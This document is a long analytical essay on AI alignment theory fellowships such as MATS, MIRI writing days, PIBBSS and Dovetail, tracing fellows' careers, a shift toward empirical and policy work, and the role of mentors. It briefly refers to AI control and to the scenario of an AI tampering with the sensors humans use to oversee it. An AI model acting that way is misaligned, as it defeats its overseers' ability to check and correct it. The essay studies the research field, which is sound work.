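David Matolcsi, one of Kosoy's fellows, wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* during a MATS scholarship to find out what infra-Bayesianism had achieved. The paper starts with the weakness in classical learning theory that infra-Bayesianism was meant to fix. Suppose an agent expects to live in a casino, where each machine pays out at random with fixed odds. It has two actions, and one is always better. A learning rule could tell it to take the worse action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and to switch permanently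 to the better one when the pattern breaks. This rule works very well in a casino, because even with 50/50 odds the pattern has less than a one in a million chance of lasting 20 steps. But in a world where the observations really do alternate, the agent takes the worse action forever.

Infra-Bayesianism should do better in such worlds, but Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone could then prove about it were "pretty weak". He thought the theory might plausibly bring the field closer to an answer. "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism", published in February 2023, sets out his wider doubts. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page links to the review in its description of Kosoy's agenda, so applicants can read a former fellow's criticism before they apply.

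## What the fellows did next and why many chose empirical work

Some of the people who trained in agent foundations still work on it. Many others now run experiments on AI models, and a few have gone into policy or forecasting. Nobody has published a full list, but staff pages, profiles and later publications show where 18 of them went.

### Eighteen careers

| Where they trained | Mainly theory | Mainly empirical work | Policy or forecasting | Other or unknown |
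|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI writing days, 2018 and 2019 | Alex Appel, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Vojta Kovařík, Linda Linsefors, Joar Skalse, John Wentworth | Hoagy Cunningham, Evan Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik, Hjalmar Wijk | Daniel Kokotajlo | 30 other authors |
| Wentworth's stream at MATS | see below | David Udell | see below | most of the stream |
| Nate Soares's team | Jeremy Gillen | Vivek Hebbar, Thomas Kwa, James Lucassen | Peter Barnett, Thomas Larsen | none |

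Gillen and Larsen were also in Wentworth's stream, but the table counts them only once.

The first row is the least complete. Pace's lists have 22 authors for 2018 and 20 for 2019, excluding MIRI's own researchers and the organizers. Hubinger is on both, so there were 41 people, and the table covers 11 of them. Several of the others posted under pseudonyms. People who left AI safety would be hard to trace, so the row overstates how many stayed in the field. It may also overstate how many stayed in theory, since Linsefors and Kovařík are easy to find as mentors at AFFINE in 2026, a theory seminar where people who had given up theory would be unlikely to appear.

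The theorists in that row do different kinds of work. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy. Skalse went on to study the theory of reward learning, which is inferring a reward function (a numerical description of a goal) from data such as behavior or preferences. Gietelink Oldenziel was a fellow at Refine and helped organize ILIAD, a conference for mathematical work on alignment. Among those who turned to experiments, Mikulik went to Google DeepMind, and Wijk went to METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. Cunningham was writing in 2019 about when a utility function constrains an agent's behavior, and in 2023 he helped show that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in language models.

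A good mentor in 2019 could hardly have predicted what each fellow would do next. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlighted posts by four fellows from that summer's writing day. Of these four, Wentworth stayed in theory, while Hubinger now leads experimental work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. The fourth, Adele Lopez, is not in the table.

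Soares's team is a better sample because we know what all six members did next. After up to a year of paid work on theory, three went into empirical work, two went into policy and one stayed in theory. METR's *Thomas Kwa*, a staff profile, shows that Kwa did interpretability research through MATS and then joined METR, where he led a well-known study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Hebbar and Lucassen went to Redwood Research, the organization of Buck Shlegeris, who had told the team late in its project what was wrong with the project.

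Larsen changed course the most. According to MATS, he trained with Wentworth and then with Soares, continued at MIRI, and left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, alongside Kokotajlo, and a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund supported Refine and Dovetail's first fellowship, so a former theory fellow now has some influence over which other theorists get funded. Barnett joined the group at MIRI that studies how governments could limit AI development and check that others comply. Gillen kept writing about goals and agency.

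Theory and experiment are not always easy to separate. MATS also profiles Johannes Treutlein, whom Hubinger mentored in summer 2022. Treutlein's projects there included a mathematical paper on rewarding honest predictions when the prediction itself can change the outcome. He began a doctorate, and since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, testing whether its alignment methods fail. Jesse Hoogland, from a later Hubinger stream, could reasonably be classed as either a theorist or an empirical researcher. He started Timaeus, an organization that applies singular learning theory to the training of real networks.

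### Surveys of whole programs

Data on a larger group is available, but it addresses a different question. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which included Wentworth's, Soares's and Kosoy's streams, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent in the main sample worked on making AI more capable, and two more reported such work after the cutoff.

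Alumni chose whether to respond, which could skew the results a lot. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 35 are known to have had an alignment job. The true share would be 22% if none of the 85 who did not respond had one, and 76% if all of them did. The real figure is probably far from both extremes, but people who are proud of their jobs are more likely to answer a career survey.

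The survey does not separate theory fellows from everyone else, but a few written answers evidently come from theorists. One respondent was doing "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI ("prosaic" alignment work assumes AI will be built much as it is today). Another planned to apply game theory and decision theory to AI safety in graduate school. A third was trying to break neural networks down into parts, because they thought good interpretability would let research on agent foundations "start properly", which would in turn make alignment research possible. A list of careers would show this person's work as empirical, although their aim is still a theory of agents.

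A later survey has more respondents but is harder to use. MATS heard from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, puts the number of alumni at 446, which would make the response rate a little over a quarter. According to the published analysis, the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. The analysis's text and table also conflict. The share working at AI safety organizations is 50 to 80% or more in the text, depending on the cohort, but 83 to 100% in the table. For one cohort of 18, the table shows 94% at a safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab, which is possible only if nearly everyone counts as both. In the text, connections and a stronger résumé are the main benefits of MATS, with skills mentioned less often. In the table, skills come first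 with 32 mentions, followed by the résumé with 30 and connections with 24.

About all we can safely conclude from this is that most of the alumni who answered still work in or near AI safety. The analysis doesn't distinguish theorists from people who train language models.

The third dataset was compiled from public profiles, so it doesn't depend on who chose to respond. It covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. About one in nine did another fellowship afterwards. The compiler estimated that roughly 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, but added that they had produced the career figures quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of working in AI safety. This dataset also has no breakdown for theory. The compiler shares the underlying data on request, so someone could add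 one by checking what each person from a theory stream has published since.

### Kwa's reason

Most fellows never explained in public why they moved, but Kwa did in his dialogue with Bird Concept and colleagues. He wrote that he was now looking for projects with better feedback loops, and that interpretability and control excited him most. He wanted to start with problems that were tractable and "clean in a computer science way", and hoped to work his way up to somewhat confused concepts, such as what it means for an AI to optimize only mildly.

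He also doubted that theory needed to come before experiment. He compared the field to biology in the 1940s and 1950s, a comparison he had heard from the interpretability researcher David Bau. John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine on paper and worked out that hereditary information had to be digital so that errors could be corrected. But Crick, Franklin and Watson needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA, and Kwa believed that nearly all progress in biochemistry since then had been empirical. Neuroscientists had told him that a way of recording every neuron would help them more than a new theory. Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent, since they can read every number in a neural network.

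This is one of the better arguments for moving to empirical work, though Kwa softened it. After a reader replied, he withdrew a similar point about physics, that anyone could have discovered relativity with enough data from satellites and telescopes. He also noted that the reader had added important context to the DNA story.

The wish for feedback explains only some of the other careers. It fits Lucassen and Hebbar, who chose an organization that tests its methods on real models. The fit is weaker for Hebbar, because in September 2023 he did not share Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems and was still excited about his own. It doesn't fit Larsen, Barnett or Kokotajlo. Someone who lobbies for a law or forecasts the next decade may wait years to find out whether the work did any good, and even then can seldom be sure, so fellows who only wanted faster feedback would be expected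 to choose interpretability instead.

Gillen had the same mentor and the same scarcity of feedback, but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the most confused problems were the most valuable for him to work on, mostly because so few others worked on them. He worried about getting stuck forever on something intractable, but didn't think he had reached that point. Fellows evidently differ in how long they can tolerate not knowing and how much they think depends on the hard problems.

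Wanting an audience may matter as much as wanting a test. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick ones, especially those that would interact with other people's work. This person did not want to write something up, get some votes on LessWrong and see it slip "into oblivion". Much the same happened to the theorems from MIRI's writing days, which impressed readers but drew hardly any comments.

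### Short programs

A ten-week program favors projects that fellows can finish in that time. Alex Altair, whose Dovetail fellows spent about three months just catching up, noticed that the projects elsewhere that led to papers mostly centered on an experiment. AFFINE's organizers argue more generally that funders and peers reward work that outsiders can easily assess, and that most programs want it within months. Because the field has not agreed on its basic concepts, they say, the only predictable way to produce such work that quickly is to accept someone's framing of the problem too early and solve a smaller puzzle within it. They argue that this steers newcomers who might have done foundational work toward "comparatively reachable but less crucial" questions.

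This probably explains some choices of project. At MATS, every fellow in the winter of 2023 to 2024 had to submit a research plan and give a presentation, and one alumnus complained that such milestones took quite a bit of time away from research. But the pressure varied. The organizers wrote that some mentors deliberately played down results and encouraged fellows to change projects often to develop better research taste.

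The shortness of the programs explains fellows' later careers less well than it explains their first projects. Kwa had a year, with no paper due at the end, and he left because of what he learned in that year. MIRI's summer fellows spent two or three weeks on a retreat where the only output requested was a blog post, and several of them still ended up doing experiments. A short program can push a fellow toward an experiment for one summer, but it can determine the next five years only if that first project leads to something else, such as a publication that leads to a job.

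### Jobs and money

There is some evidence that this happens. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked fellows what stood between them and a career in alignment. Most obstacles shrank during the program, above all the lack of a mentor and of collaborators, but funding became a bigger obstacle. At the end, more than 60% named their publication record as an obstacle. A fellow with that concern has an obvious reason to prefer a project that yields a conference paper by spring over one that may yield a definition in two years.

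The choice also depends on who is hiring. Redwood Research, METR and the safety teams at AI companies hire people for empirical work. Agent foundations has never had many employers, and a large share of the jobs were at MIRI, where Kwa knew of no plan to hire for the kind of theory his team had done. A theorist without such a job usually lives on grants for a few months or a year at a time. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short grants too stressful to go back to. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

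Funding also affects which mentors a newcomer can find. According to Rocket and colleagues, the number of fellows MATS could accept depended partly on its funders' enthusiasm for that round's mentors, and MATS then chose fellows to suit the mentors. In the winter of 2022 to 2023, MATS offered agent foundations with Wentworth, Soares, Hebbar and Kosoy. A year later, only Kosoy of those four was on the list, although a few other mentors also did theoretical work of different kinds. A mathematician who applied that second winter hoping to work on agency had fewer mentors to choose from, regardless of their views on feedback loops.

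But the jobs could be an effect of the interest in empirical work as well as a cause. If experienced researchers decided on the merits that experiments on language models were the best use of money, they would create jobs for that work. Higher demand for empirical researchers doesn't show that the fellows who took the jobs chose them because of the funding. Larsen and Barnett clearly didn't choose their work that way, since they moved into a part of the field with few established employers at the time.

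### Something new to study

When MIRI's first summer fellows met in 2015, no AI system could hold a conversation or write a working program. Anyone who wanted to understand a general-purpose agent had little choice but to think about idealized ones. Titles from the writing days reflect this. Of the 28 posts from 2018, only a handful mention machine learning, and the rest are about source code that reasons about itself, the foundations of probability and similar puzzles.

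ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two months after Kwa, Hebbar and Barnett started with Soares. At the end of the year, Kwa said that he understood the alignment problem much better, but that there was a "huge confounder" because the whole field had more concrete research directions than ever before. He also described an explosion of good work on interpretability and control. This meant that, for the first time, researchers could leave theory and still work on alignment. The share of PIBBSS projects on language models or network training also rose, from a third in 2023 to two thirds in 2024.

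The timing fits this explanation, which also covers people from different programs with different mentors. It accounts well for Cunningham, who had a question about agents in 2019 and a language model to look inside in 2023. Udell is a similar case. In summer 2022 he was comparing small image classifiers in Wentworth's stream. The next year he worked with the researcher Alex Turner and others on steering a language model by adding numbers to its internal state while it writes. This method can be tested within minutes, for example by checking whether the model has started talking about weddings.

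The availability of language models doesn't explain why Hubinger was thinking about trained networks at MIRI in 2018. It also doesn't oblige anyone to study them, since Wentworth, Gillen and Kosoy had access to the same models and continued with theory.

### Less time for theory

Several of the people who left theory came to expect dangerously capable AI soon, and for them this changes which work makes sense. Suppose a theory of agency would take ten years to become useful to developers, while an evaluation takes one. If dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the theory has about a 60% chance of being ready in time:

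0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The evaluation has a 95% chance, which is better, but not enormously so. If the yearly chance is 30%, the evaluation's chance falls to 70%, and the theory's to less than 3%:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

So the quick project's advantage grows from a factor of about 1.6 to about 25. A theorist who accepts the second estimate can still believe that the world needs theory most, but conclude that getting more time comes first.

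That describes Barnett's reasoning fairly well. In September 2023 he wondered whether, even if MIRI's picture of alignment was entirely right, the technical side was too hard, so people like him should turn to communication and politics. Larsen and Kokotajlo now work on this kind of forecast. The shortage of time best explains the moves into policy, which the wish for feedback does not explain.

AI may be weakening the argument by making theory faster. AFFINE's organizers quote Abram Demski, who felt in 2026 that a recent version of Claude had taken him past "some sort of tipping point" in being able to keep making progress. They expect AI systems to become very good at well-specified problems, such as those in mathematics, but much less good at finding the right question. If so, alignment research would still need people for what MIRI called deconfusion, and those who left theory for lack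 of time may have left just as it was speeding up. But the organizers making this prediction run a theory program, and they admit that people cannot easily judge intellectual work of a kind they could not have done themselves.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI as an organization reached a similar conclusion about time. By the end of 2020 it had given up the private, software-based research it had been recruiting for. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy first, communication second, and research third. It had become more pessimistic about technical alignment work producing results before advanced AI arrived. That June, MIRI and its agent foundations researchers, including Scott Garrabrant, parted ways, and the researchers continued independently.

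This removed the most obvious place for a newcomer to go after a fellowship. When MATS ran its 2024 survey, one respondent was doing agent foundations at MIRI, on a team that was no longer there by the end of the summer.

MIRI announced its change of priorities too late to have caused the earliest moves. Kwa and Larsen had both left in 2023, and Hubinger had also gone to Anthropic before the announcement. MIRI's change looks more like another instance of the same shift than its cause, since its leaders were reacting to the same slow progress and fast-moving AI as everyone else. Barnett is the exception, because MIRI's new priorities let him move into the policy research he had been considering without changing employers.

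### People who would have moved anyway

Wijk and Hubinger didn't need a reason to leave agent foundations, because they had never quite taken it up. Wijk's post from the 2019 writing day, "Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment", shows that he was already thinking about ordinary machine learning while at MIRI's retreat. Hubinger had assumed from the start that advanced AI would resemble today's systems. Kwa, who has a computer science degree from Caltech, wished while still on Soares's team that someone would spoon-feed him "concrete computer science problems".

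Larsen, by contrast, recalls in a testimonial for MATS that without the program he would have spent the time teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own on which parts of alignment were important. The program gave him one. If this is common, some people start in theory because it resembles what they enjoyed at university, and leave when they learn more about the problem. A mentor who sends such a person elsewhere has done well, even if that leaves fewer theorists.

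The field can also become more empirical without anyone changing direction. MATS grew from one mentor in 2021 to about 100 in 2026, and most of the newcomers applied to do experiments. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability. Almost none of those fellows had abandoned theory, but they outnumbered the people who worked on theory.

Telling these effects apart would require following everyone who applied to the theory streams and comparing how often accepted and rejected applicants later chose experiments. No program has published such a study. The 18 careers suggest that no single explanation accounts for all the moves. Language models, for fellows who went into experiments, and short timelines, for those who went into policy, together explain most of them. Kwa cited feedback as the reason for moving, and it was plausibly part of the reason for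 several others. Available jobs also made the moves easier.

### Wentworth's postmortem

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth is sure that the shift was a mistake. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He believes most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones humanity must solve to survive.

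His main explanation is selection. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, join a program such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors would fool a human. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she has no idea how to solve it, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on AI safety via debate. After a few months he has visible results, though it is hard to measure whether they will matter. He feels that he is making progress and gets another grant.

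A few rounds of this can change what most of a field works on. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, and that each year four fifths of those on easy problems continue but only one fifth of those on hard ones do. After two years, 32 people are left on the easy problems and 2 on the hard ones, so 94% of the field is doing easy work, even if no one has been lazy or dishonest.

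Wentworth applies the same idea to AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI meets two safety thinkers. One thinks that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, and the other has a view that, loosely interpreted, permits it. The company adopts an even more convenient version of the second view, and its safety team works on that.

He also gives a psychological explanation for individual choices. Another newcomer, Carol, realizes that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether people could manage without reliable feedback from those sensors. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for instance by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem.

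Alice is very much like Barnett, who spent a year on hard problems, decided they might be too hard and went into technical governance. Carol is harder to match to a real person. Kwa worked on the hard problems for most of a year before he left, and he could explain why he was leaving. It is also hard to see what would count against the idea of flinching, because Wentworth expects people to find a new rationalization whenever someone argues them out of the old one. A researcher therefore has no way to show that a change of direction was a considered decision.

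The selection argument has a different limit. It explains why empirical work would come to dominate, but it doesn't establish whether that is bad. Wentworth acknowledges in a parenthesis that the same process would take place if the easy problems were the right ones. He refers readers to other essays on whether they are, and asks them not to reopen that argument under this one.

He had tried to train people, including in his MATS stream, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. His remedy is to recruit people who already have roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community of their own. In his experience, they see ways to approach the hard problems that others don't. He blames the field's recruiting through student effective altruism clubs for bringing in "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools".

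A year later, a reviewer of the post objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Figures from Rocket and colleagues partly support this objection. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, 28% of fellows had a doctorate or were working toward one, but only 10% had finished one, so few would have met Wentworth's standard. The reviewer also considered much of the supposed searching under streetlights to be correct prioritization, because a problem has to be tractable before anyone can make progress on it. Another reviewer liked the account of flinching but disagreed that researchers must always confront the big problem directly, arguing that people with well-developed research taste can do great work by following their curiosity.

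### Kidd's case for touching reality

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, had answered a milder version of Wentworth's complaint a year earlier. About a third of MATS's final projects in summer 2023 were evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behavior, and a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. A reader worried that MATS was concentrating on work with clear feedback and visible results at the expense of more speculative ideas, and suggested that it would be healthier to cut those shares by at least half.

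Kidd disagreed. He replied that MATS was mainly a program for prosaic alignment, so most of its research ought to be of that kind. He believed that projects that frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. MATS also supported speculative agendas, such as agent foundations, but chiefly for their "exploration value". One of them might change how everyone thinks about the problem, and they were a hedge in case the main approach failed. He acknowledged that funders' preferences also influenced the choice of mentors, and asked for introductions to funders with different preferences. But MATS had turned away only about two people who offered to mentor, so it wasn't rejecting large numbers of theorists.

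Kidd does not show how he arrived at his expected values, and Wentworth does not show that anyone can solve the hard problems. They disagree most about how hard alignment is and how much one can learn about it from current models. Kwa once drew a diagram for his interviewers that clarifies the first disagreement. It has AI capabilities on the horizontal axis and alignment progress on the vertical axis, and represents research agendas as arrows with different slopes and lengths.

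In an invented example, AI becomes dangerous when capabilities reach 10, and work on existing models adds 3 units of alignment for every 4 units of capability, because understanding models also helps people improve them. If alignment takes 6 units, the field solves it when capabilities are at 8, shortly before AI becomes dangerous. If it takes 9, the field solves it when capabilities are at 12, which is too late, and the work has brought the danger closer. A theoretical agenda that adds 3 units of alignment for every unit of capability would then be the better choice, provided it makes any progress. Kidd's position makes sense if alignment takes about 6 units and theory is barely progressing, while Wentworth's makes sense if it takes 9 or more and somebody, perhaps a physicist, can make progress on theory.

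Not every theorist agrees with Wentworth. Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organize ILIAD, which Wentworth praised as one of the few places where research was heading in the right direction. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns but thought blanket dismissals were silly, and he did not want the conference drawn into a culture war. He found sparse autoencoders exciting and debate vitally important, and thought frightening demonstrations, though not deep science, probably did far more to influence policy.

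Tsvi Benson-Tilsen takes a harder line than Wentworth. In an online exchange, he argued that newcomers should hear from the start that mainstream safety work, despite its feedback and funding, inevitably searches where it is easiest to look. He also argued that funders should move a lot of money to promising young people who want to work independently on the core difficulties. Interpretability researchers often reply that they will get to the hard questions later, with better tools. Benson-Tilsen grants that this may be partly true, but wants people to distinguish what a field is addressing now from what it might address later.

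The other participant suggested building new streetlights, meaning finding ways to collect observations about questions that currently lack them. For example, researchers could check whether a model trained on images and a model trained on text arrive at the same concepts, which bears on how an AI's concepts relate to human ones. As far as this person knew, nobody had seriously tried, probably because the field is large and has few people in it. Benson-Tilsen liked the idea but doubted that enough such opportunities exist, and did not regard language models as minds in the relevant sense. When asked how a theorist should then get feedback from reality, Benson-Tilsen answered that theorists have to look at minds and think about them, that the only minds so far are human, and that introspection gives the best access to those.

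## How far the mentors' judgement replaced the missing feedback

Introspection is a weak check on a newcomer's ideas, so fellows depended on what other people told them. Programs varied a lot in how much fellows heard and from whom.

| Program | Length | Contact with mentors | How precise the problem was | Who judged correctness | Who judged relevance | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
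| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | Two to three weeks | Some hours with MIRI researchers | Mostly vague | Fellows and MIRI researchers | MIRI researchers | Blog posts, several hires, the start of one influential paper |
| Wentworth's training, late 2022 | Six weeks | Four group workshops a week | Varied by exercise | Physical tests and other fellows | Wentworth | Definitions, drafts, research plans |
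| Soares's team | About a year | Four hours a day, one week in six | Vague | The team | Soares | Toy models, one conceptual paper |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 12 weeks | Varied by mentor, plus weekly check-ins | Varied by project | Mostly the fellows, from their own fields | Mentors and organizers | Interesting progress by 6 to 10 of 20 fellows, few write-ups |
| Refine | Three months | One generalist for five fellows | Fellows found their own | Shimi and the fellows | Shimi | About 25 posts, no radically new agenda |
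| Dovetail, first cohort | Three months, then four more | One mentor for four fellows, weekly group meetings | Broad agenda | Mostly the fellows | Altair | Four explainers, two small results, two opinion pieces |
| Dovetail, 2025–26 | Ten weeks, up to a year for some | Two leaders for a small group | Precise in some projects | Anyone who can follow the proof | The leaders, partly before the start | An extended theorem, talks |
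| AFFINE | One month | Many mentors, none assigned | Open | Other fellows | Organizers, by choosing the topics | No output required |

Several people could usually judge whether a piece of work was correct, but its relevance was nearly always judged by one person or a small group who already agreed on a lot.

### What the mentors supplied

A mentor can supply a problem, check for errors, judge relevance and pass on research habits. Few of these mentors supplied a precise problem. Vanessa Kosoy and, later, Dovetail did so for some fellows, but Soares expected his team to find its own problems, and Shimi built Refine around the idea that participants would do the same.

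Even an exercise meant to produce feedback can fail without a definite problem. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes one in which fellows imagined a computer that returns the output of any program within microseconds. They had to write a program for it, such as one that works out a bacterium's goals from a low-level description of it. The exercise was supposed to reveal which steps stay hard with unlimited computing power. Rohan could not see how to start any of the programs, so he never reached a step that failed.

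In almost every program someone caught the fellows' errors, though often it wasn't the mentor. Barnett noticed that Gillen's model agent could not plan to gather evidence, and readers on the forum corrected Wentworth's fellows. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair's weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, without enough detail for the fellows to follow one another's work. Altair partly made up for this by inviting outside researchers to the group's chat server, and the fellows organized their own sessions to read papers and textbooks.

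Mentors did judge relevance, but sometimes too late. Soares's team lost months to work he did not find promising. The 2022 PIBBSS fellowship led to three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors, which is a better sign of progress than the organizers' own estimate. A busy mentor is unlikely to keep working with someone whose research seems pointless, though some of these collaborations may have been between fellows.

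Fellows gave mentors the most credit for research habits, but nearly all the evidence is the fellows' own opinion. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that 60 fellows with 15 mentors rated those mentors 8 out of 10. This rating covers all of MATS, including its many experimental researchers, and a fellow can be very happy with a mentor whose advice is wrong.

### Frequency and accuracy

A hypothetical fellow who works five days a week for 12 weeks would get 60 results by running one experiment a day, but 12 verdicts by meeting a mentor once a week. With a mentor who is available one week in six, as Soares was, the fellow would get two blocks of meetings.

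At four hours a day, the two blocks add up to 40 hours of conversation, more than three times as much as 12 one-hour meetings. But if the fellow takes a wrong turn at a random point in the five weeks between blocks, the mentor can't object until two and a half weeks later on average. With weekly meetings, the average delay would be about half a week.

Raemon, who interviewed Kwa in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, was looking for ways to make feedback on confusing research faster, less noisy and richer. Speed and noise are different problems, and meeting more often can solve both of them without making a mentor's verdict accurate. Suppose a mentor scores a project's relevance out of 10. Each score is off by a bias b, which is the same at every meeting, and by a random error of typical size s, which changes from one meeting to the next. After n meetings, the average score has a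 typical error of:

√( b² + s² ÷ n )

If b is 2 and s is 3, the typical error is 2.9 after two meetings, 2.2 after 12 and 2.0 after 60. Further meetings cannot bring it below 2, because the mentor makes the same mistake every time.

A second mentor helps more. If the two mentors' biases are independent and equally large, and the fellow meets each of them six times, the typical error is:

√( 2² ÷ 2 + 3² ÷ 12 ) ≈ 1.7

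That is better than 60 meetings with either one. It may help explain why a single conversation with Buck Shlegeris taught Kwa something that months with Soares had not.

The calculation assumes that the mentors are wrong in different ways. In a comment on Wentworth's post *Most People Start With the Same Few Bad Ideas*, a senior researcher from another discipline argues that insiders in a young field tend to share tools, analogies and background knowledge as well as hypotheses. The commenter suggests teaming insiders up with experienced outsiders, and admits a personal interest as one of those outsiders.

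Experiments can be biased too. In one of Wentworth's workshops, fellows read the abstracts of experimental papers and explained how each experiment might fail to measure what the researchers thought it did. Sixty results from a badly designed experiment can all mislead in the same direction. A researcher who suspects this can design a different experiment and compare the results, but a fellow who suspects that a mentor is wrong about relevance usually has only another person's opinion to check against.

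### Evidence from other sciences

In fields with better feedback, good teachers matter a great deal. This is hard to measure by comparing graduates, because the best students tend to go to the best departments. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids this problem by studying the Nazi government's dismissal of 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors (18%) in 1933 and 1934, most of them because they were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost nobody. Students had not anticipated the dismissals when they chose their departments, so the quality of their teachers changed for reasons unrelated to the students' own talent.

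The data cover 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger scores each professor by how often other researchers cited their papers from 1925 to 1932, and each department by its professors' average score. If three professors score 1, 2 and 3, their department scores 2, and losing the best one lowers the department's score to 1.5. Waldinger compares how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in those that did not.

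Raising a department's quality by one standard deviation increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. These effects are large, since only 24% of all the students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors. Lifetime citations rose by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11.

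*Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the same dismissals, finds that professors' productivity depended on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their local department. The suggested reason for the contrast with young researchers is that they don't yet have a professional network outside their university. Newcomers to agent foundations seldom have one either, so a program could help them a lot just by introducing them to people.

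Waldinger's measure describes whole departments, while Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied individual mentors. They used records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They formed groups of six mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They included only those of the winner's students who graduated before the prize, or at least ten years before it in a stricter version, so that few could have chosen the mentor because of it.

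After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues found that these students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize themselves as the students of the matched mentors. For about ten years after graduating they had fewer citations than the other group, an average of 28 a year against 37, but then they overtook it. Across the whole sample, students did best when they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. They did worse when the mentor had many students.

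Ma and colleagues suggest that future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put in writing, such as how to select a problem and frame a question. This is very close to research taste. But they did not measure tacit knowledge directly, and the prizewinners' students may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for.

Mentors may also help most when the student can already do research. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as doctoral students and as postdocs, and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than doctoral mentors. If the same is true in alignment, it supports PIBBSS's decision to recruit people with research experience.

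None of this shows what a mentor adds when the mentor also lacks feedback. The German mathematicians had spent their careers in a field where colleagues checked every proof and used or ignored the results. Most of the mentors in Ma and colleagues' data could test their ideas by experiment or proof. Both studies compare mentors with better and worse records, in fields where a good record is fairly strong evidence of good judgement. Nobody can yet rank mentors in agent foundations by how often they judged relevance correctly.

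The measures of success would not carry over either. Prizes, citations and professorships depend on other scientists' opinions. A chemist's opinion of a result is informative because the chemist can try to reproduce it. In a small field without such tests, a fellow could get citations and jobs mainly by agreeing with the people who cite and hire.

### Skill or prediction

Fellows who spent a long time with a mentor came to judge ideas differently. They may have acquired a real skill that will take years to show, as the prizewinners' students did, or they may mostly have learned to predict what their mentor would say. Barnett talks about putting on his "Nate-hat" to see why a proposal will fail, which he could do in either case.

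Wentworth tried to prevent the second outcome. In the comments on his post, he says that he normally gives fellows very little feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to get used to deferring to him. When he did give them intensive feedback for a few days, he told them that they were building a "John model", which they should keep separate from their own. Several times since then, when he has disagreed with a participant, the participant has replied that their John model had predicted the disagreement. So they could predict his views without sharing them. Wentworth grants that this is not quite direct evidence that they kept their own way of seeing the problem.

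Keeping the two apart must be harder for someone who doesn't have a view yet. On the first day of Wentworth's later training, he had fellows pair up, find something about alignment they disagreed on, and then repeat this with new partners. Rohan realized he mostly had no views of his own.

In *Most People Start With the Same Few Bad Ideas*, Wentworth estimates that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He thinks, very tentatively, that his program saved the median participant about three of those years, because their project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of people three years further along. But a participant who had only absorbed Wentworth's opinions would also seem to him further along. He also suggests a simple measure of progress, how often people switch projects. It has the same weakness, since participants who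 adopt a mentor's opinions will drop the projects the mentor dislikes.

Mentors in general may be poor judges of which protégés are most successful. Ma and colleagues mention an older study of 62 highly productive mentors at research universities. When naming their most successful protégés, these mentors overwhelmingly chose those whose careers were nearly identical to their own. In the much larger data on prizes, protégés did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors.

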